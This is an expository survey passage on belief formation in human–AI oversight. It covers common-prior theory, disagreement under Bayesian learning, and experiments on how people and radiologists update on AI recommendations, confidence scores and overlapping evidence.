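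*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a geometric argument that when two people have no common prior, there is a bet both will like whatever they learn. A person's prior must be a weighted average of their possible posteriors. Suppose the overseer will assign an event a probability of 0.75 or 0.90, depending on what she learns, and the developer will assign it 0.50 or 0.65. Her prior must lie between 0.75 and 0.90 and his between 0.50 and 0.65, so they cannot be equal. Both will then like a bet on the event at any price in the gap, such as 0.70. When there are more possibilities, a flat surface separating the two sets of priors replaces the price.

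#### Why the gains must be common knowledge

In the example with four kinds of task, the two people share a prior, yet on a task of kind A they seem able to bet against each other. Suppose a ticket pays 12 if the AI is right. The overseer values it at 6 and the developer at 4, so if the developer sells it to the overseer for 5, each expects to gain 1 and knows that the other expects to gain too.

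Neither the developer nor the overseer should take the bet once they consider when the other would accept it. The developer would refuse to sell on a D. So if the overseer knew that the task was a C or a D, he would sell to her only on a C, when the ticket is worthless, and she should refuse. That leaves only A and B, where he would be selling a ticket worth 6 for 5, so he should refuse too.

#### What the test can and cannot show

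Sebenius and Geanakoplos showed in 1983 that a common prior rules out such bets between people who do not mind risk. According to Morris, the converse first appears in his own 1991 thesis, though a 1990 paper by Nau and McCardle implies it. Feinberg later found it independently. His *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000) states the condition for a common prior to exist purely in terms of people's current knowledge and beliefs, which answers much of Gul's first objection. For models with infinitely many states, his result needs a technical condition called compactness.

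The absence of bets is poor evidence that people share a prior. Morris points out that if people can bet only on the outcome, and not on what others know, fewer differences in belief lead to a bet. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, he also shows that private information on both sides can keep people with different priors from betting. Each person will take either side of a bet at good enough odds, but declines at odds in between because the other may know something they don't.

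The test also can't be carried out in full, because common knowledge has infinitely many levels and a researcher can ask about only a few. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, shows that if no one's prior rules out anything that another's allows, then for any finite number of levels there is a model with a common prior that matches everyone's beliefs up to that level. In Kind A, a small example of this, the overseer and the developer disagree and each knows the other's number, but a common prior still fits because this mutual knowledge doesn't extend to the next level. A researcher who asked the two only for their own beliefs and their beliefs about each other's beliefs could not rule out a shared prior.

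### When does experience produce shared beliefs?

The usual defence of the common prior is that people learn. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces this argument to Savage. A Bayesian who gives the truth some positive probability will eventually learn it from informative signals, so two people who see the same signals will end up agreeing.

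Different starting beliefs can converge quickly when both parties see the same evidence. The vendor's AI in the earlier example is right 90% of the time if it is strong and 50% if it is weak. Suppose the overseer starts out 80% sure that it is strong, and the developer 20% sure. If both see it get 9 of 10 tasks right, the overseer becomes about 99% sure and the developer about 91%. After 18 of 20, both are more than 99.7% sure.

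*Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996) studies players who repeat a game and reach a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable pattern in which their beliefs fit everything they see. If players see the true state after each round, their beliefs about how often each state occurs must be correct, and therefore shared. If they see nothing, they can keep any beliefs.

Dekel and colleagues are particularly critical of models in which players have different priors but correctly predict each other's strategies. One of their examples can be adapted to two overseers who use an AI that labels each task as urgent or routine. Half the tasks are urgent, and the AI labels them all correctly. Each overseer can choose a flexible plan worth 0.75, or specialise in one type of task and earn 1 if the label matches her specialty and 0 if it doesn't. The first overseer specialises in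 urgent tasks because she thinks 90% are urgent, and the second specialises in routine ones because she thinks 90% are routine.

Both expect to earn 0.9, and both are right about how the AI labels tasks. But once they have seen enough labels, they know that half are "urgent" and that specialising earns only 0.5, so both switch to the flexible plan. The experience that could teach them the AI's strategy also corrects their beliefs about the tasks.

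In this example, seeing the labels is enough because each overseer's payoff depends only on the label and her own plan. Most overseers care whether the AI is right, which a label or a report may not reveal. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy, with the success rates of the Confidence Game (90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones), and an honest AI reports high confidence on exactly the easy ones. An overseer who sees the reports but never the outcomes might think that it reports high on all 40 hard tasks and only 20 of the easy ones. That also makes 60 high reports. A developer with access to the outcomes knows that high reports lead to success 90% of the time, while she believes the figure is 50%. (Rejecting the AI's work can also hide outcomes from her and so preserve a wrong belief.)

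For their main results, Dekel and colleagues also assume that types are drawn anew each round. An overseer usually works with one AI whose type stays the same. She may learn a great deal about that system from its record but little about how common strong systems are, so she and the developer can disagree again when a new version arrives.

Dekel and colleagues' criticism implies that a modeller who gives the overseer and the developer different priors should usually also let them be wrong about the AI's strategy, as the subjective-belief prediction does. They do not conclude that modellers should always assume a common prior.

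### Lasting disagreement about the same evidence

The argument from learning can fail even when everyone sees all the signals. Savage's result assumes that people know how the signals relate to the truth, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that a very small doubt about this can leave a large and permanent disagreement.

Their simplest example has two possible states and two possible signals. Suppose the overseer and the developer watch the AI take a long public test. The overseer is 99% sure that a strong AI would pass 79–81% of the items and a weak one 19–21%. She gives a 1% chance that the test is uninformative, in which case every pass rate is equally likely for either type. The developer thinks the same, except that his ranges are 84–86% and 14–16%. She initially gives the AI a one-third chance of being strong, and he gives it two thirds. The AI then passes 85% of the items.

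| Items seen by both | Overseer's probability that the AI is strong | Her probability that its next recommendation is right | Developer's probability that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.63 | 67% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 0.76 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 0.63 | over 99.9% |

After 100 items, the overseer can attribute the difference between 80% and 85% to chance, so she and the developer almost agree. After 10,000 items, chance is no longer a believable explanation, so she concludes that the test is uninformative and returns to her prior. With a threshold of 0.7, she overrides the AI at first, accepts its work after 100 or 1,000 items, and overrides it again after 10,000. The developer would have accepted its work throughout. By the end, both give the AI about an 85% chance of passing the next test item, but they disagree about what this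 implies for her own work.

A better result than an overseer expected can make her less confident. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this counterintuitive claim with the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there would impress the president more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. In the standard model, people never have such doubts, because they attribute any surprising frequency to chance, however large the sample.

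Whether people disagree permanently depends on how quickly each person's probability falls for pass rates further from the one she expects. Suppose an overseer's probability falls with the square of the distance. A pass rate of 60% is 20 points from the rate she expects from a strong AI and 40 points from the rate she expects from a weak one, so it favours a strong AI by only 4 to 1, however little she initially doubted those expectations. If her probability falls as fast as a normal curve, the same pass rate becomes overwhelming evidence of a strong AI as her initial doubt shrinks, and people still come to agree.

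Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small, beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate, as they do in the table after 100 items. A common prior can therefore be a good approximation for people who have seen a moderate amount of the same evidence, even if it would fail with much more.

### Conditions under which beliefs are not shared

These results identify several situations in which an overseer may not share the beliefs of an AI or its developer:

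- Both know exactly what the other believes, and neither moves. By Aumann's theorem, either their priors differ or one of the conditions that Lederman lists has failed. If a bet is always commonly known to attract both of them, no common prior fits.
- Each thinks that their own prior has the better origin. By Hanson's result, two Bayesians who know of each other's different priors must disagree about how those priors arose.
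- They have the same prior but don't know it. As Lederman's examples show, each may then mistake the other's evidence for optimism or pessimism and fail to learn from it.
- They never had a common starting point. An overseer with twenty years of practice and a language model trained on text were never in the same position, so Gul's objection applies, and only their present beliefs can show whether a common prior fits.
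- One of them sees outcomes that the other does not. Dekel and colleagues show that beliefs need only fit what each player observes, and reports without outcomes can fit very different beliefs.
- The AI is new or has just changed. The learning that could have brought their beliefs together has not happened yet, and experience with the old version may say little about the new one.
- They read the same test differently. In the example based on Acemoglu and colleagues, a difference of five percentage points in the expected pass rate was enough to keep them apart after 10,000 shared results.
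- One of them gives the truth a probability of zero. Savage's argument then no longer applies, and no amount of evidence can lead that person to the truth.

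## How do people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation?

Nearly every overseer in the models so far revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, even when her prior is unusual or she interprets a test in her own way. To apply the rule, she must know how often the AI makes a recommendation when it is true and how often when it is false, but users of real systems seldom know this. Economists say that such users face an unknown data-generating process (DGP). In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Matthew Kovach, Daniel Martin and Gerelt Tserenjigmid studied how people respond in this situation.

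### Guessing ages with an AI's help

The researchers showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. Half of the people pictured were over 21 and half were under, but participants did not know the proportions. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation that read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. One randomly chosen belief determined their chance of a $6 bonus, under a rule that rewards honest reports. After excluding 68 rounds in which time ran out, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs.

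One group of 189 participants received no information about the AI. The other 188 learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it correctly classified about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Neither group saw the true ages during the task.

People barely changed their beliefs when the recommendation confirmed an extreme prior. If they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their belief changed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They changed their beliefs most when the recommendation contradicted an extreme prior. Priors of 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after an "over 21" recommendation. Changes were smaller when the AI contradicted a moderate prior. For example, a prior between 40% and 50% rose by about 8 points.

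People who were told the AI's accuracy behaved almost identically to people who were not. This is a weak test of whether accuracy figures help, because both groups had similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. The uninformed group guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, and the informed group's estimate after the experiment was only 68%.

The averages also don't show how rarely people changed their answers. Participants kept the same answer in 78.6% of cases, and 32 of them never revised. When they did revise, they moved by about 36 points on average.

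### Three rules for revising a belief

The researchers compared three rules, each of which can be worked through for a participant with a prior of 2.5% who sees "over 21".

Distorted Bayesian updating starts from the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so the recommendation favours "over 21" by 2.75 to 1. The rule is

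posterior odds = 2.75^b × (prior odds)^c × k.

Bayes' rule is the case in which b, c and k all equal 1. A person with b below 1 underweights the recommendation, and a person with c below 1 underweights their own prior. The parameter k captures a general lean towards one answer. The best-fitting values were b = 0.51, c = 0.78 and k = 1.15. With these values and the participant's prior odds of 1 to 39, the formula gives posterior odds of about 0.11, or a probability of 10%, compared with 7% under Bayes' rule.

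The contraction rule comes from Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, who designed it for people who do not know how a recommendation arises. They point out that the most useful recommendations are often complete surprises, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Under their rule, a person mixes her prior with a representative belief r, which is what the recommendation on its own suggests to her:

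posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × r.

After "over 21", the fitted weight w was 0.70 and r was 85%. The participant therefore moves to 0.70 × 2.5% + 0.30 × 85%, or about 27%.

Inertial updating, from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, treats the recommendation as a limit on what one may reasonably believe. "More likely over 21" agrees with any probability of at least 50%. The person finds the belief n that is nearest to her prior and agrees with the recommendation, then goes part of the way there:

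posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × n.

For the participant at 2.5%, n is 50%, so with the fitted w of 0.44 she moves to about 29%. If her prior had been 50% or more, it would already have agreed with the recommendation and she would not have moved. A looser version lets people read more into the words, so they might take "over 21" to mean a probability of at least 68%. That was the fitted cutoff. The fitted cutoff for "under 21" was 41%, and the weight on the prior was 0.59.

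| Recommendation and prior | Observed average posterior | Distorted Bayes | Contraction | Inertial | Inertial with fitted cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 21", 2.5% | 32% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| "Over 21", 45% | about 53% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| "Over 21", 95% | about 95% | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| "Under 21", 97.6% | 78% | 91% | 78% | 71% | 74% |

(The middle two rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range of priors.)

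#### Which rule fits best

The researchers compared the rules on 100 random splits of the data, each time estimating them on 70% and predicting the rest. The inertial rule with fitted cutoffs had the smallest error in every split. It captured about 95% of the predictable variation in posteriors, compared with 91% for both contraction and the simpler inertial rule and 42% for distorted Bayes.

A flexible rule can fit well without explaining much, so they also fitted each rule to made-up data in which posteriors rose with priors and moved in the recommended direction. The simple inertial rule, which has one adjustable number, left 56.5% of the error made by a rule that never updates, while contraction, which has four, left 2.3%. The simple inertial rule therefore ran a much greater risk of failing on the real data. Two of the three researchers had helped devise the simple inertial rule, but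 they had committed to comparing rules on held-out data before collecting any data.

No single rule fit everyone best. When the researchers fitted the rules to each person separately, the inertial rule with personal cutoffs was the most accurate for 32.4% of participants, distorted Bayes for 32.1%, the simple inertial rule for 22.5%, and contraction for 13.0%. Contraction and the inertial rule with personal cutoffs had nearly the same average error, well below that of distorted Bayes.

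Even the best aggregate rule describes the average revision better than a typical one. With a weight of 0.44 on the prior, the simple inertial rule predicts no revision larger than 28 points, but the people who revised their beliefs moved by 36 points on average. The smooth curve comes from combining many cases in which people did not revise at all with a few large revisions.

Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher still gave its recommendations about 3 percentage points more weight, and those who were 10 points more confident in their own judgement gave them about 3 points less.

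### Why Bayes-style rules fail near certainty

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so the same evidence moves a moderate belief much further than an extreme one. A recommendation that multiplies the odds by 2.75 raises a prior of 50% to 73%, but a prior of 2.5% only to 7%. Participants did the opposite, moving from 2.5% to 31.8% but only from 45% to 53%. A Bayesian would make the first revision only if the recommendation multiplied the odds by about 18, and the second only if it multiplied them by 1.4.

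The distortions cannot fix this, because for any values of b, c and k with c positive, the predicted change shrinks to zero as the prior approaches zero. A Bayesian whose prior is exactly zero would not change it after any recommendation, but participants with extreme priors often changed their beliefs a lot. Someone who reports 0% may only mean "very unlikely", so the researchers also tried treating such reports as small positive probabilities, which did not change the ranking of the rules.

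### When is a revision an error?

The 2.75 figure is an average over all the photographs. A participant who has already looked at a face needs the AI's rates for similar faces, which even the informed group did not have. If she thinks the AI recommends "over 21" for 90% of young-looking people who are over 21 and for 5% of those who are not, she should raise her estimate that the person is over 21 from 2.5% to about 32%. If she thinks the AI recommends it equally often for both groups, she should not change her estimate. For any single revision, some belief about the AI would justify it, as long as the prior and the posterior both lie strictly between 0 and 1.

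Dominiak and colleagues prove more generally that almost any way of revising beliefs is Bayesian for some belief about when each message appears, provided that it responds in the right direction to plain facts. So without information about how the recommendations arise, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare with a participant's answer.

Their proof relies on the condition, which Samet also used, that a Bayesian's prior is an average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is. Researchers could still test this condition by asking participants what they expect the AI to recommend. Suppose a participant's belief would rise from 2.5% to 31.8% if the AI recommended "over 21". An "under 21" recommendation could lower her belief by at most 2.5 points, so if she is Bayesian, she must expect "over 21" no more than about 8% of the time. The inertial rule fails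 the condition, because a person who changes her belief after one message and keeps it after the other could be Bayesian only if she had thought the first message impossible.

Another way to limit the possible excuses is to specify why the person doubts the figures. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model someone who gives weight t to the stated rates and 1 − t to another account of where the message came from. Suppose an overseer gives equal weight to the stated rates of 82.5% and 30% and to the possibility that the AI is flipping a coin. She then updates as if the rates were 66% and 40%, so her belief rises from 50% to 62% instead of 73%. An experimenter would see underreaction, even though the overseer applied Bayes' rule correctly.

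Experimenters could detect this kind of distrust by making a message rarer without changing the ratio of its rates. If the overseer fully trusted the rates, only their ratio would matter, and her revision would stay the same. A message that appears in 8.25% of true cases and 3% of false ones has the same ratio of 2.75 to 1, but it would take the doubtful overseer only to 52%, because a coin flip would produce it far more often than the stated process would. Suspecting a coin flip also makes every revision smaller, so it cannot explain the large moves from extreme priors.

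People can disagree even when they share a prior and accept the same information. Suppose two doctors think that no improvement, partial improvement and complete improvement are equally likely, and an AI reports that complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial. Each doctor adopts the nearest belief that fits the report, but they measure distance differently. Both measures are standard, and both reduce to Bayes' rule when the information is a plain fact. Here, though, one doctor puts the chance of no improvement at 33.3% and the other at 34.6%. This small gap comes only from the choice of measure.

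A researcher can call a revision an error only after giving participants the relevant rates, measuring what they believe the rates to be, or finding a pattern that no such belief could justify. People can miss a chance to be more accurate without making an error in this sense. If a belief counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the recommendation and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time.

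### Learning to read a confidence score

A confidence score gives the overseer more information than a bare recommendation, but she still has to decide how far to trust an AI that reports 80% confidence. In an experiment reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

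People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw accurate confidence scores, and the AI raised their accuracy by 7.2 points instead of 11.9. Only 26% of them noticed that the AI was overconfident. The underconfident AI led people to reject good advice and raised their accuracy by 6.5 points.

The failure to notice need not reflect poor reasoning, because an overseer would need to see the outcomes of about 84 tasks before the gap between 70% and 80% exceeded two standard errors. In a second experiment with 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback on each practice task. Now 74% recognised the overconfidence. Participants accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly.

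#### Practice with feedback

People do better with more practice and a clearer pattern. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each judgement. The AI was marked right half the time in every group.

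| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants working with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. When the scores were reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

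Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple rule for turning stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + s × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is general trust in the AI and s is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to the surprise, the difference between the outcome and v. For the overconfident AI, the average fitted values imply that participants initially took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right, and about a 32% chance after 50 trials. The rule corrects errors step by step without calculating a Bayesian posterior, and it matched 75% of participants' judgements.

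The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the cases correctly, and participants saw the outcome whether or not they had accepted the AI's answer. Unlike participants in the city experiment, they had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

#### When confidence happens to mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on 10 puzzles. The researchers called it calibrated on the 8 puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the 7 where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

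Advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The measure of appropriate reliance, which counts cases such as adopting right advice or answering correctly despite wrong advice, fell from 0.47 to 0.25. People gave up right answers more readily when wrong advice sounded confident, and they stuck with wrong answers when right advice sounded unsure.

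These effects are large, but they do not measure what a better-calibrated AI would achieve. All participants used the same AI, and the researchers sorted its advice by whether its confidence happened to match the outcome, which has the same flaw as grading reliance by outcome. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low labels, the label was right 8 times, little better than chance. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order. The experiment does show that people follow expressed confidence when they cannot check it, but Li and colleagues' comparison of separate groups is better evidence of the harm from miscalibration.

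### What this does to models that assume Bayes' rule

Whether a recommendation changes a decision can depend on which rule people use to update their beliefs. Suppose a doorman should admit someone only if the chance that they are over 21 is at least 70%, and the AI recommends "over 21". If he applies Bayes' rule with the AI's average rates, the recommendation changes his decision whenever his prior is between 46% and 70%. Under the fitted contraction rule, his prior must be between 64% and 70%. Under either fitted inertial rule, the recommendation never changes his decision, because a belief that starts below the rule's cutoff cannot end up above it, and both cutoffs are lower than 70%. A model built on Bayes' rule could therefore greatly overstate how many decisions the AI will change.

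The order of recommendations can also affect a person's final belief. A Bayesian who treats two recommendations as independent ends up with the same belief whichever comes first. Under the fitted contraction rule, a person who starts at 50% ends at about 50% if "over 21" comes before "under 21", but at 55% if the order is reversed. Ke and colleagues show that their rule can produce a lasting bias towards recent advice and make people's beliefs diverge. The age experiment could not test this, because each face came with only one recommendation.

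A subjective-belief prediction can avoid the problem for a single decision by measuring the overseer's posterior directly. An equilibrium model still requires an updating rule, because its AI must forecast how she will respond to each report before sending it. Assuming Bayes' rule is most defensible for overseers with long practice and prompt feedback, as in the experiment by Li and Steyvers. For someone facing an unexplained recommendation, the age experiment supports a rule under which she ignores a recommendation that agrees with her and moves only part of the way towards one that disagrees, though about a third of its participants behaved more like distorted Bayesians.

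## What happens when the AI and the overseer draw on the same evidence?

In the age experiment, participants studied each photograph before they saw a recommendation based on it. When an AI agrees with the overseer, it may be adding new evidence or repeating evidence she has already counted. She therefore needs beliefs about both the AI's accuracy and how much its information overlaps with her own.

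In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Either flag on its own raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If the two make their errors independently, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI always flags the same patients as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who knows both error rates exactly may therefore still not know how likely disease is when both flag a patient.

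### What the AI adds to her own evidence

Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the most it can reduce a person's expected loss. The value the AI adds is therefore the expected loss from the overseer's best decision using only what she already knows, minus the expected loss from her best decision when she also has the AI's information. An accurate AI can add little value in this sense if it mostly repeats what she knows.

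One way to measure how much evidence the AI and the overseer have in common is to treat evidence as a pool of separate cues, such as individual test results. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the overseer already has.

Suppose an overseer wants to estimate the cost of a repair and has no prior information about it. Each cue equals the true cost plus an independent error with a variance (average squared error) of 1, so the average of n cues has an error variance of 1/n. She has 9 cues and the AI has 4, 3 of which she also has, so λ is 3/4. The AI reports the average of its cues.

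The overseer's own estimate has an error variance of 1/9, or about 0.111. She and the AI have ten different cues between them. If she knows which three they share, she can work out the AI's fourth cue from its average, then average all ten and reduce the variance to 1/10.

If she instead treats the two averages as independent, she acts as if she had 13 cues. She gives her own average a weight of 9/13 and the AI's a weight of 4/13. Each shared cue counts twice, for a total weight of 2/13, and each of the other seven has a weight of 1/13. The error variance is the sum of the squared weights:

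3 × (2/13)² + 7 × (1/13)² = 19/169 ≈ 0.112.

This is slightly worse than having no AI. The overseer is also overconfident, because she believes the variance is 1/13, or about 0.077. She treats two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

She could avoid most of the damage without knowing which cues were shared. If she knew only that λ was 3/4, she would do best to put a weight of 1/7 on the AI's average, which would give a variance of about 0.107.

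### When does double-counting outweigh the new information?

Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the AI's information minus a penalty for misusing it. When the loss is squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the overseer's estimate and the best possible one. In the repair example, the value of the information is 1/9 − 1/10, or about 0.0111, and the penalty is 19/169 − 1/10, or about 0.0124. An overseer who used the information perfectly would incur no penalty, so the AI could not make her worse off on average.

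The balance depends on how much evidence the AI has. In the table, the overlap is always 3/4 and the overseer always has 9 cues, which give her an error variance of 0.111 without the AI.

| AI's cues | Cues shared | Overseer with AI, neglecting overlap | AI alone | All cues used well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

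With 4 cues, the AI makes her perform worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. With 8 cues, she and the AI do better together than either does alone, which they call complementarity. With 12 cues, the AI does better without her, so Amin and colleagues recommend automation. In this example, the AI starts to help her above 4.5 cues and does better alone above about 10.9.

This sequence is typical of intermediate overlap. If λ is below 1/2, most of the AI's cues are new to the overseer, and even a weak AI helps her despite her mistake, although a strong enough AI still does better alone.

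At high overlap, combining the overseer's judgment with the AI's is never the best option. This can happen only if the overseer also has prior information. Without a prior, an AI that repeated all nine of her cues would do no harm, because every cue would count twice and the average would stay the same. With a prior, double-counting gives the cues too much weight relative to the prior. Suppose her prior is worth nine cues, and the AI also has nine cues, eight of which it shares with her. Either alone would have an error variance of 0.056, but hers would rise to 0.059 with the AI's help. When the prior is worth as much as her own cues, this range starts at an overlap of 3/4. Within it, the best arrangement switches directly from the overseer alone to the AI alone.

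Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better option as AI improves, but this result holds only because the overseer in their model never learns to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and the overseer's. They also argue that this overlap stays roughly constant if a better AI just draws more cues at random from the same pool. Access to a new kind of data could change the overlap.

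#### How under-weighting can help

An overseer who neglects overlap may also give the AI's evidence too little weight, and the two mistakes can offset each other. If she counted the AI's four cues as worth only two, her error variance would be about 0.107, lower than if she worked alone. Persuading her to trust the AI fully would then make her estimates worse.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this combination for yes-or-no decisions. If an overseer ignores overlap but gives the AI half the weight she should give an independent source, a weak AI does harm only when λ exceeds 3/4, rather than 1/2. The same discount is a disadvantage when the AI is strong, because she wastes much of its new information.

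### Do people notice the overlap?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people neglect correlation even in simple laboratory tasks without AI. They scored each participant's neglect on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the correlation and 1 means ignoring it.

| Task | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Correlated signals | 0.68 |
| Correlated signals, higher stakes | 0.65 |
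| Correlated signals, simpler task | 0.00 |
| Independent signals | 0.05 |

Each of these groups had 47 people, and individuals varied widely. Higher stakes barely helped, but a simpler task eliminated the typical person's error. Drawing people's attention to the correlation also had large effects, so Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the calculation but approach the problem the wrong way.

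Kong and colleagues looked for the same mistake in people using AI. They analysed data on 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although people gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the weight required by Bayes' rule. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone.

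The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The estimates are inconsistent with people ignoring the overlap completely, but with so little overlap, accounting for it barely changes the best answer. The data therefore provide little evidence about how well people would cope with an AI that shared most of their evidence.

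### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

A radiologist and an AI that examine the same image are likely to share much more evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers always showed them the X-ray but varied whether to add the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

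The experiment had three designs:

- 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The repeated readings in the last two designs show how a person's assessment of the same patient changes with AI. To judge accuracy, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. This standard is expert opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis, but the main results also held under several others.

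The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

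#### Too little weight, and the wrong comparison

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the distorted Bayesian rule from the age experiment, which puts weight b on the AI's evidence and weight d on the radiologist's own. A Bayesian radiologist would set both weights to 1 and judge the AI's evidence by the AI's record on cases that look the same to her. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had seen.

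Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, favours the finding by 4 to 1. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should move to 50%. Under the fitted rule, she moves to about 30%. But if the AI's prediction reflects only evidence she has already counted, she should stay at 20%. She can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still react too strongly to a particular prediction.

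A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. About 15% of the cases had the finding, so an AI prediction of 30%, taken alone, is evidence for it. Suppose she sees a clear shadow and estimates a 60% probability, and the AI usually predicts 50% for similar images. The AI's 30% should then lower her estimate, but if she treats it as independent evidence, she raises it. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' average probability estimate, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered hers.

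Under-weighting the AI's advice cannot alone explain why the AI did harm. If a radiologist uses her own evidence correctly and adjusts her belief in the right direction, but not far enough, she changes her decision only when a Bayesian would change it too.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how treating the AI's evidence as independent of her own would move the radiologist in each assessment. In the 22.5% of assessments where it would move her in the wrong direction, the AI increased her average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where it would move her in the right direction without overshooting, the AI reduced her average error by 0.095. The fitted rule predicted the direction of both effects but understated their size. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it depends on their estimates of what each radiologist had seen. Even so, it is much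 more specific evidence of correlation neglect than the lack of an average benefit.

The rule describes the radiologists as a group better than it describes each one, since 48% of them improved with AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin's re-analysis of the data, found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

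Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For one common finding, they calculated that radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases if missing it is very harmful, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to send many more cases to radiologists who see the prediction.

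#### What may have changed since

The experiment used CheXpert, an AI from 2019 that used only the X-ray and gave probabilities without reasons. A more accurate AI that used the same image would provide more new information, but it would also strengthen the case for automation. One that also used the clinical history would draw on evidence that only the radiologist had in the experiment.

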